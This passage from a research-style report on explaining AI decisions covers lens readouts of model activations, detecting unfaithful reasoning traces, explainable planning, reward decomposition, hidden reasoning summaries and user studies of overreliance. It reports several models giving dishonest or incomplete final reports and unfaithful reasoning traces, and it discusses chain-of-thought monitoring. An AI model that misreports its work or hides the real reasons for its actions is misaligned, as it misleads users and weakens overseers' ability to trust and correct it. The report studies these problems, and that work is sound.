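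The pattern may vary between models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated eleven groups of these experiments on three models and found that different groups succeeded in different models.

### What a sincere model would leave out

If reports draw on this small set of words, a model could sincerely report everything available to it and still leave out most of its computation. Gurnee and colleagues give an example. When Claude continues a passage whose lines are all about the same width, it can break each new line in roughly the right place. It must be tracking the width, but no numbers appear in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties does not move the line break. When someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear in the readout and Claude answers 46. The same swap then changes its answer to 65.

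A question can therefore reveal hidden information, but perhaps not the information the user needs. Claude's answer gives the width of the lines, but that doesn't mean Claude knows the width determined where it broke them. Similarly, the travel program could say which flight was first on the page, since it can reread the page, but it may never represent whether that position raised the flight's score in a form it can report.

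Models also leave out things they could say. The researchers asked Claude to choose between two policies, then forced its reply to begin with the one it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases Claude argued for the forced choice without objecting.

The lens can only show concepts that are a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and many ideas may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by generating candidate phrases and scoring each against the activation. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise. Readouts also lack grammar, so if one from the travel program contained "first", "nonstop" and "Denver", a reader could build several stories from it, including the one about the missed connection.

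### Detecting unfaithful traces

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use the lens to judge whether a trace is faithful. They feed each question and trace to a small model, Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, and record activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. Using questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, they find the words that best match how the two traces' activations differ. For a new trace, they measure how strongly its activations match those words, in which layers, and how the match changes as the trace goes on. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace as faithful or unfaithful. Faithful traces matched words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" more strongly than unfaithful ones did.

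The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 50%. Across five datasets, their method averaged 74.9% with Qwen and 73.7% with Llama, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best alternative with each model. Results with Llama ranged from 88.4% on traces involving planted hints to 62.1% on biomedical questions.

These scores are promising for a detector, but they probably don't come from reading the computation behind the answers. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the traces, so the activations mostly show how a small model processes text it didn't write. The computation that produced that text is missing. Anything the classifier detects in those cases must be recoverable from the question and the trace, and a stronger model might find it by reading them. The only language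 models tested as judges had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The labels are another weakness. In four of the datasets they come from expert annotators, who, if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, can judge only plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the fifth, a trace that followed a planted hint counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and a good reader could check for that acknowledgment without seeing any activations.

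### Predicting what would change the decision

A better test of a readout is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of odd behaviours from realistic conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B said that a function called randomNum returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

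The researchers then showed another AI model, the predictor, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use natural language autoencoders, lists of active features, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Predictors with these tools did no better than those that read the conversation alone. The result held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better ways of using the tools did not change it.

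The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of cases. The study did not test the Jacobian lens, whose word lists can't express such a link. It also excluded methods that alter the prompt or the activations, since using them could come close to running the experiment itself.

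Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used descriptions to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, whatever they changed about the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened under other conditions. This is plausible, because an activation records one run of the model, and whether the hint caused the error depends on what the model would have answered in another run without it.

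Anyone with access to the model can answer that question by making the change and running the model again. For the travel program, they would shuffle the six flights and count how often it still books the one at the top. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one or two dollars.

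## Explaining a long run of actions to a user

Shuffling the six flights can explain one booking, but an agent that arranges a whole trip may take hundreds of actions. It searches for flights, hotels and transfers, rejects most of what it finds, changes its plan when a website fails, and may hand part of the work to another agent. An early choice may make sense only because of a much later one, so a user could read a separate reason for every action and still not understand why the agent planned the trip that way. Researchers in automated planning worked on this problem years before language models could book travel, and their answers are more precise than anything available for today's agents.

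### What the agent has to remember

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, use the term explainable agency for an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their example is a robot that carries out a military mission and then answers its supervisor's questions. They say it should be able to:

- state which alternatives it considered while planning, what it expected from each, and why it chose one of them
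- report what it did, in as much or as little detail as the listener wants
- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted
- put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar

To explain a long run of actions to a user, an agent needs a memory that stores its options, the values it gave them and its reasons for choosing between them. It answers later questions by looking up these records.

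A conventional planning program can keep such a record because it computes with these things directly. Its model lists the possible actions and what each one requires, changes and costs, and the program searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. If it rejects the Denver flight because the total cost is higher, it can store both totals, which faithfully explain the choice. A language-model agent can write "rejected Denver, tight connection" in a file, but that note is more generated text and may be as unfaithful as a reasoning trace.

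### Asking "why not?"

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that users may ask: why the planner did something, why it didn't do something else, why its choice is cheaper or safer than theirs, why something is impossible, and, while the plan is running, why it needs to change or why it doesn't. They warn against empty answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal". A useful answer often points to a later action. In their electricity network example, the planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because there will be no room left to reconfigure the network by the evening peak.

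When the user names an alternative, they suggest trying it:

1. Follow the original plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently.
2. Take the user's action.
3. Plan the rest of the task again from there.
4. Compare the total costs, or report that the planner can no longer reach the goal.

Suppose the user asks why the travel program didn't book the $190 Denver flight. That flight lands after the last hotel shuttle, so the user would need a $95 taxi, for a total of $285. The nonstop flight costs $260 and arrives in time for the $20 shuttle, for a total of $280. The Denver flight would therefore make the trip $5 more expensive, which nobody could see by comparing the flights alone.

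With this method, the planner might cancel the $190 flight and go back to its original plan. Fox and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding it from returning to the point where the user stepped in, although it may still return to that plan later. A weak planner might also miss the best way to continue from the user's suggestion, which would make the suggestion look worse than it is. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) similarly turns the user's question into a constraint, such as "the trip must include the $190 flight", and has the planner solve the problem again under that constraint.

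Fox and colleagues describe software for answering questions about changing the plan. It lists the facts the plan depends on and alerts the planner when one of them changes. If the shuttle stops running, for example, the program can identify that as the reason the plan no longer works. The plan doesn't need to change if the hotel closes its pool, because it doesn't depend on the pool.

### Correcting the user's picture

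A good plan can look wrong to someone who has a different picture of the situation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the arm movement is pointless. They propose that the robot should explain its plan by correcting the person's picture until the plan looks like the best one available:

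*C*(π, *M*′) = the lowest *C*(*p*, *M*′) of any plan *p*

Here π is the agent's plan, *M*′ is the user's model after the corrections, and *C* is the cost of a plan under that model. Every correction has to agree with the agent's model, and the agent searches for the smallest set that works. For the robot, the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm is enough.

This version of the flight example ignores transfers and assumes that the user knows only the fares. The travel program is now a planner that counts three costs besides the fares. It estimates a 25% chance of missing the Denver connection and values the lost day at $400, which adds an expected $100. The other two costs are bag fees of $35 on the Denver flight and $40 on the nonstop flight. The other four flights are worse with or without these added costs.

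| What the user knows | Denver flight | Nonstop flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fares only | $190 | $260 |
| Fares and the risk of a missed connection | $290 | $260 |
| Fares, the risk and the nonstop flight's bag fee | $290 | $300 |
| Fares, the risk and the Denver flight's bag fee | $325 | $260 |
| Everything | $325 | $300 |

The smallest explanation is the risk of missing the connection. The language-model agent gave the same reason for its booking, but here the risk is one of the costs the program used to choose.

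The explanation can still fail if the user later learns about the nonstop flight's bag fee, because the Denver flight then looks better again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, that no further correction can overturn. Here it consists of the risk and the Denver flight's bag fee. Once the user knows both, the nonstop flight looks better whether or not they also learn about its bag fee.

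How much this shortens an explanation depends on the problem. In tests on simulated rover missions, the person's model differed from the planner's in ten ways, but the smallest explanation needed only one or two corrections. In delivery problems with five differences, it needed four or five. The search also takes much longer when there are more differences. On four block-stacking problems, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

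More seriously, the method assumes that the agent already knows the user's picture, in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Even if both assumptions hold, there may be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value these differently, although they are equivalent in theory.

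The method also treats every disagreement as the user's mistake. If a lost day would cost this user only $100, the expected loss is $25, which brings the total cost of the Denver flight to $250, compared with $300 for the nonstop. The program should then switch to the Denver flight instead of trying to convince the user that the nonstop is better. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the user to respond to an explanation and perhaps correct the agent's model, but their algorithm changes only the user's model.

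### Agents that learn by trial and error

Some agents have no explicit plan to explain. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many such agents estimate the total future reward that would follow from each possible action, called its Q-value, and take the action with the highest one. A single number doesn't reveal what the agent expects to gain or lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate estimate for each type of reward and add them up:

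*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum over reward types *c* of *Q_c*(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the estimates type by type.

Suppose the travel program had learned the costs in the table this way. Compared with the Denver flight, the nonstop flight scores +100 on missed connections, −70 on the fare and −5 on bag fees, a total of +25. When there are many types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list. They keep the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, the 100 points for missed connections are enough to outweigh the 75 points of disadvantages. They then add the fewest disadvantages needed to show why the agent needs all of those advantages, in this case only the fare. The user learns that the nonstop flight costs $70 more but avoids an expected loss of $100,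 and the explanation omits the $5 difference in bag fees.

Each estimate covers everything the agent expects to happen from then on, so a few numbers can cover hundreds of later actions, although they don't show what those actions are. The agent also adds up these same numbers to make its choice, which is a big advantage over an explanation in words.

The estimates for each type of reward can still be wrong about the future. Under an earlier training method, each estimate assumed that the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. In a simple grid game, an agent standing directly below some treasure kept walking into a wall because its estimate for gold assumed that it could still collect gold elsewhere, and taking the treasure would have ended the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues changed the training so that every estimate assumes the agent will take the action that is best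 overall. They proved that the estimates then become correct with enough training, at least when the problem is small enough to store each one in a table.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed such estimates as bars to people with no training in AI, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Eight of the 124 participants noticed that the agent had wrongly learned to expect penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars.

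Designers have to divide the reward into meaningful types before training. A language-model agent chooses actions by scoring tokens, and no part of a token's score is labeled "fare" or "missed connection".

### What users of language-model agents see

These users have to rely on records and text, which come from different places and leave out different things.

| What the user may see | Who writes it | What it leaves out |
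|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software that runs the agent | Reasons, and options the agent considered but didn't act on |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | Usually another model | Much of the trace, and anything the trace itself omitted |
| Progress notes | The agent, sometimes with a summary by another model | Any step the agent doesn't comment on |
| Final report | The agent | Whatever the agent doesn't mention, such as failed attempts |

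When Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it let users see the model's thought process. Now, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model summarises it, and with the newest Claude models developers get a summary only if they ask for one. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, developers using its models can also get only summaries, and must request them. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an option that returns summaries of the model's "raw thoughts".

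OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 models, explains why the company hid the traces. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor them for signs of trouble, such as manipulation of the user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to follow its policies or please readers, and it did not want users to see the resulting text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision has disadvantages. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing other companies from training models on the traces, and objected to the policy as a developer. Anthropic's guide gives only "preventing misuse" as its reason.

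The monitoring argument is a good reason not to polish the traces, but a company could still show the unpolished text to anyone who asked for it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that developers can get the raw traces of OpenAI's open-weight models, but not those of the models it hosts itself. The commercial argument is a better explanation for this difference than the monitoring argument.

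A summary can omit reasons that the trace included, and it can't restore any that the trace left out. If a trace mentioned a real influence 70% of the time and the summary kept 80% of those mentions, the user would find out about the influence 56% of the time.

Recent Claude models can write a progress note before each tool call, with what they have found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these notes as written for the person watching, not as reasoning. The models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, which are probably the runs that users find hardest to follow. If a developer turns on full summaries, the notes and the reasoning summaries come back in the same form, with no labels to distinguish them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that the commentary from OpenAI's open-weight models is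 also separate from their reasoning and may be an after-the-fact explanation.

### When another model did the work

In a long run, the model that answers the user's question may not have the reasoning behind the early actions. Newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default. OpenAI's guide gives an example in which the software discards reasoning between steps of a conversation, but the guide advises developers to pass it back when the model is using tools. Whether an agent can reread its reasons for an earlier booking therefore depends on the company and the settings.

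Developers may also switch models partway through, perhaps to save money. Anthropic's guide says that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, so the software drops it in a switch from Fable to Opus. If the user then asks about the flight, Opus has to explain Fable's choice from the visible record alone.

The same problem arises when an agent delegates. Suppose the travel program has a second agent look for a hotel and gets back one sentence, "The Harbour Inn is the best option at $180." If the user asks why, the travel program can only repeat the sentence or guess, because it has no record of the search. The request itself might also be wrong. If the user wanted a hotel near the beach but the program requested one near the airport, the second agent's search may look faultless. The user could find the error only in a log that includes the messages between the agents.

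### Checking the report against the log

The final report is the part users are most likely to read, and it can be false. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sometimes dishonest about the fake software bug in the test by Gurnee and colleagues. A report can also mislead by omission, as when Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention the code tool's conflicting result.

Some false reports could come from software faults. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with its reasoning turned off, occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the user might read about a booking that the software never made. OpenAI warns that if developers lose the label that separates interim comments from final answers, the system can mistake one for the other. The last message the user sees could then be an interim comment such as "I'll book the hotel next."

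Users could find these errors in the log, but few will read hundreds of entries. One solution is to have software compare the report with the log. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for questions about scientific papers. It splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the papers, and marks both unsupported claims and relevant findings that the answer left out. For the travel program, such a system could check "I booked the nonstop flight for $260" against the airline's confirmation page and point out that the report omitted two failed payments. The system would need testing, because the language models PaperTrail uses to extract claims can make mistakes too. Showing users the mismatches may not be enough either, since the researchers who tried PaperTrail trusted the answers less but relied on them about as much.

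Reasons are harder to check than actions. A user can confirm from the log that the Denver connection left 50 minutes to change planes, but not that this affected the agent's choice. If the log stores the pages the agent saw, someone can rerun the booking step with the flights shuffled to see whether the choice changes. Finding out whether the $190 flight would have led to a better trip takes longer, because someone has to make the agent book that flight and let it finish the task, as Fox and colleagues do with planners.

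This is much easier with a planner, which can recalculate the rest of the trip from its model. A language-model agent has to repeat every later step, either on live websites, where prices may have changed, or on copies of those sites. It may also arrange the trip differently each time, so the developer needs many runs with each flight. Few people would do this for a $70 difference in fares. A more practical report would link each claimed action to its log entry and label the reasons as the agent's own untested account.

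## What explanations do to the people who read them

A user who reads that the Denver connection leaves only 50 minutes will probably feel better about the $260 booking, whether or not it was a good choice. Researchers test whether explanations also help people notice bad choices by showing them a mix of right and wrong AI answers with different kinds of explanation, and recording which answers they accept.

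### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, while reliance is the act of doing so, and either can occur without the other. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people may also rely on a system too much because they want to avoid responsibility for a decision. Trust is warranted if the system is likely to be right, so people with warranted trust accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

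Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the percentage of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting output that is right. A study has to count both. Suppose an AI is right nine times out of ten, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. Their accuracy rises by 8 points, because they gain 9 on the right answers and lose 1 on the wrong ones, but they catch fewer of the AI's errors.

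Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that reliance on an AI should be judged by whether people defer to whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI, and not by how each case turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the AI's answer, even in the rare case when it is wrong. This standard is fairer to the person making a single decision, but over many decisions, the share of wrong answers people accept still shows whether an explanation helps them spot errors.

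### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test of reasoning traces as explanations. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. They knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by.

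Each of the five groups had 25 participants and saw the answers in a different form. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full reasoning trace. A third saw another model's summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial products show. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, both written afterwards by a different model.

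The paper reports how many right answers people accepted and how accurate their judgments were overall. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. Therefore

wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For the trace group, this gives 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | False trust |
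|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.8% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

Traces made people accept many more right answers, but people caught wrong ones about as often as before. (The paper also reports how often people accepted wrong answers. Those figures differ slightly and imply that the trace group caught 46.0% of wrong answers and the answer-only group 45.8%.) Arguments for the answer had a similar effect, with slightly fewer errors caught. Only the group that saw arguments on both sides was clearly better at both accepting right answers and catching wrong ones.

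False trust, the paper's main measure, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But by their measure, the group that saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. The measure falls whenever people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. So it makes traces look better than no explanation, although traces did not help people catch errors.

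The study is too small to settle much. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. The share of right answers accepted rose from 60.9% to 76.0%, which is only just more than that. The two-sided group's gains of 6 to 7 points are well below it. So there is fair evidence that traces persuade people, but only a hint that two-sided explanations improve their judgment.

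The two-sided text was also not always informative. In the example printed in the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer listed possible slips, such as getting −1 for a step that equals 1, but did not claim that R1 had made any of them. Objections like these could apply to almost any answer. They may even make people's judgments less accurate when they already know the subject. When participants said they knew the solution, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides, though the second figure may rest on as few as 13 judgments.

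After each problem, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of R1's own traces. People evidently can't tell which text comes from the process that produced the answer. Finding a trace confusing was still a useful warning sign. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged 66.7% of answers correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged only 55.8% correctly.

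### Persuasion before and after language models

Researchers had seen this pattern before language models wrote explanations. Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI did even better alone. One example is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. It measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they caught its errors. In the house-price figures that Bansal and colleagues take from it, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model's help and $200,000 for the model alone. When the model is more accurate than people, an explanation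 can raise their accuracy just by getting them to follow its advice.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and to lower it when the AI was wrong, though the drop appeared only for beer reviews and the LSAT.

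The study also tested explanations that argued for each of the AI's two most likely answers. These did not significantly improve final accuracy on any of the three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. This is a reason for caution about the two-sided result from Palod and colleagues, although the settings differ. Anyone can read a beer review and form an opinion, but people depended on the text for the exam problems.

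*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read a model's standard explanations generally thought its answers to multiple-choice questions were more accurate than they were. The model's own confidence scores were a better guide to its accuracy. Koch (2026), reviewing related work in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, adds that longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Koch also describes an experiment in which people who solved LSAT-style problems with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a baseline for unaided people but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

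*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations helped in one of three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. In the second experiment, with 100 people, explanations of visual puzzles again gave no significant improvement over the answer alone.

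The third experiment gave 80 people ten LSAT questions, with an AI that was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

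The model-written explanations improved both kinds of judgment, and the group that read them was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. The gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance, even with 20 people per group. The evidence on corrected errors is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistics for it as for accuracy, and one set is probably a copying error. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The expert explanations, taken from the study by Bansal and colleagues, were limited to two sentences, so length or detail may matter more than who wrote them. The visual and verbal experiments used different models as well as different tasks.

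Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the wording of the question, but has to turn a sentence about shapes back into a picture before checking it.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if the AI draws its path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. For other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, an explanation that lists the most important factors describes the AI's process but gives no way to check the prediction.

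One paper lists 29 results from earlier studies of people working with an AI. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the team failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three others, the explanation did not allow verification and the team outperformed both, but it also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both.

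The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes, a study of quiz players, also seems to be on Bansal and colleagues' list of studies where the team did not beat the AI. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are a better test because they directly varied how much effort checking took.

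Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its choice, and others also saw its path highlighted. On small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no notable difference to overreliance, which means accepting the AI's wrong answers. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and seems to have raised accuracy. In further experiments, people relied on the AI too much less often when its path was easier to check, and a path described in words ("left, up, right, up") was harder to check than a highlighted one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being correct.

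Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, and that overreliance is often a choice and not an unavoidable bias. A simple version of this is that people check when

chance of an error × cost of the error > effort of checking

If the travel program books the wrong flight one time in ten, and each wrong booking costs the user $70, checking a booking is worth $7 of the user's time. Few people would repeat the whole search to save $7, but many would glance at a table.

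The maze task favours explanations because the researchers drew a path through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so anyone who looked could see the error. A language model's argument for a wrong answer rarely contains such an obvious fault. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an AI often makes a bad decision for a believable reason. It may also give a bad reason for a good decision, and someone who notices the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch.

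The mazes are a real case of what Jacovi and Goldberg only imagined, an unfaithful explanation that helps people decide. The AI was simulated, so there was no computation for the highlighted path to describe, yet the path helped people. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than the chance to check. They accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults, or help users learn over time what a system can do. (Whether developers should rely on after-the-fact explanation methods at all is a separate dispute.)

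Checking one claim in an explanation may not be enough to check the decision. In a variation that Fok and Weld propose but did not test, the AI says which of three exits is nearest and draws the path to it. The reader can confirm that this path works, but not that the paths to the other two exits are longer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three shortest paths would help. The answer about Denver has the same weakness, since it covers only two of the six flights. A table of all six, with fares and connection times, would let the user quickly check whether the nonstop flight is the best, though it wouldn't show anything about how the program chose.

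This account fits the exam study, in which Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not check the answers. It also implies that long runs of actions are a hard case, because the effort of checking grows with every step. None of these experiments asked people to review such a run.

### Putting the evidence within reach

A designer can give the underlying evidence to people who need to check answers. Warren and colleagues had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while the rest saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation.

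The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. People relied on wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Participants read less when they had an explanation, opening 55 to 57% of the evidence documents with either kind and 83% without one. In this study the reduced reading did no measurable harm, perhaps because people could still check the documents when an explanation seemed wrong. Easy access to the documents probably helped too, since only 10 to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. An agent's report that links each action to a log entry may work much better if the entry opens beside the report.

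Even evidence can mislead people who judge it by its appearance. Some participants in the fact-checking study found documents more believable because they contained statistics, although the researchers had hidden the sources. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), experienced trivia players competed in teams with AI agents and read the agents' explanations before answering. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best signs that an agent was right. But the players' choices were more closely associated with surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

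The players more often failed to adopt a correct AI answer (3.9% of the cases where it could have helped) than gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one (1.7%). They switched answers appropriately 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so this difference may have arisen because the agents cited clues more often on easier questions.

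### Making people think first

Another approach is to keep the explanation the same but change when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. In the ordinary versions, these appeared immediately. Three other versions each added one step before people saw the suggestion: making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

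When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the versions that encouraged thinking. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who answered the same questions without AI.

Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time in the versions that encouraged thinking and 56% in the ordinary ones. Encouraging thinking made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, so it must have made them less accurate when the AI was right. The versions that encouraged thinking also seemed more complex to people, who tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them handle the AI's errors better. A company that chose its design by user ratings would probably pick the one that led to more overreliance.

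Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more, but the evidence for this difference is mixed. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, these people's success rate when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

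The user's effort is a serious drawback for an agent, because a traveller who has to choose a flight before seeing the program's choice has already done much of the work the program was supposed to save.

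## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The colleague who would have preferred the cheaper flight probably has no legal right to an explanation of the booking, because the main laws on automated decisions apply to decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide on loan applications. The agent refuses an applicant and, when a clerk asks why, writes that the applicant has not been in the same job for long enough. Whether passing this reason on to the applicant is enough depends on which law applies, because the laws differ in what a company must explain and to whom.

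### The logic actually applied

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company uses someone's personal data to make a decision about them. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

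In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing further, but the authority responsible for enforcing the court's decision thought the company had done enough.

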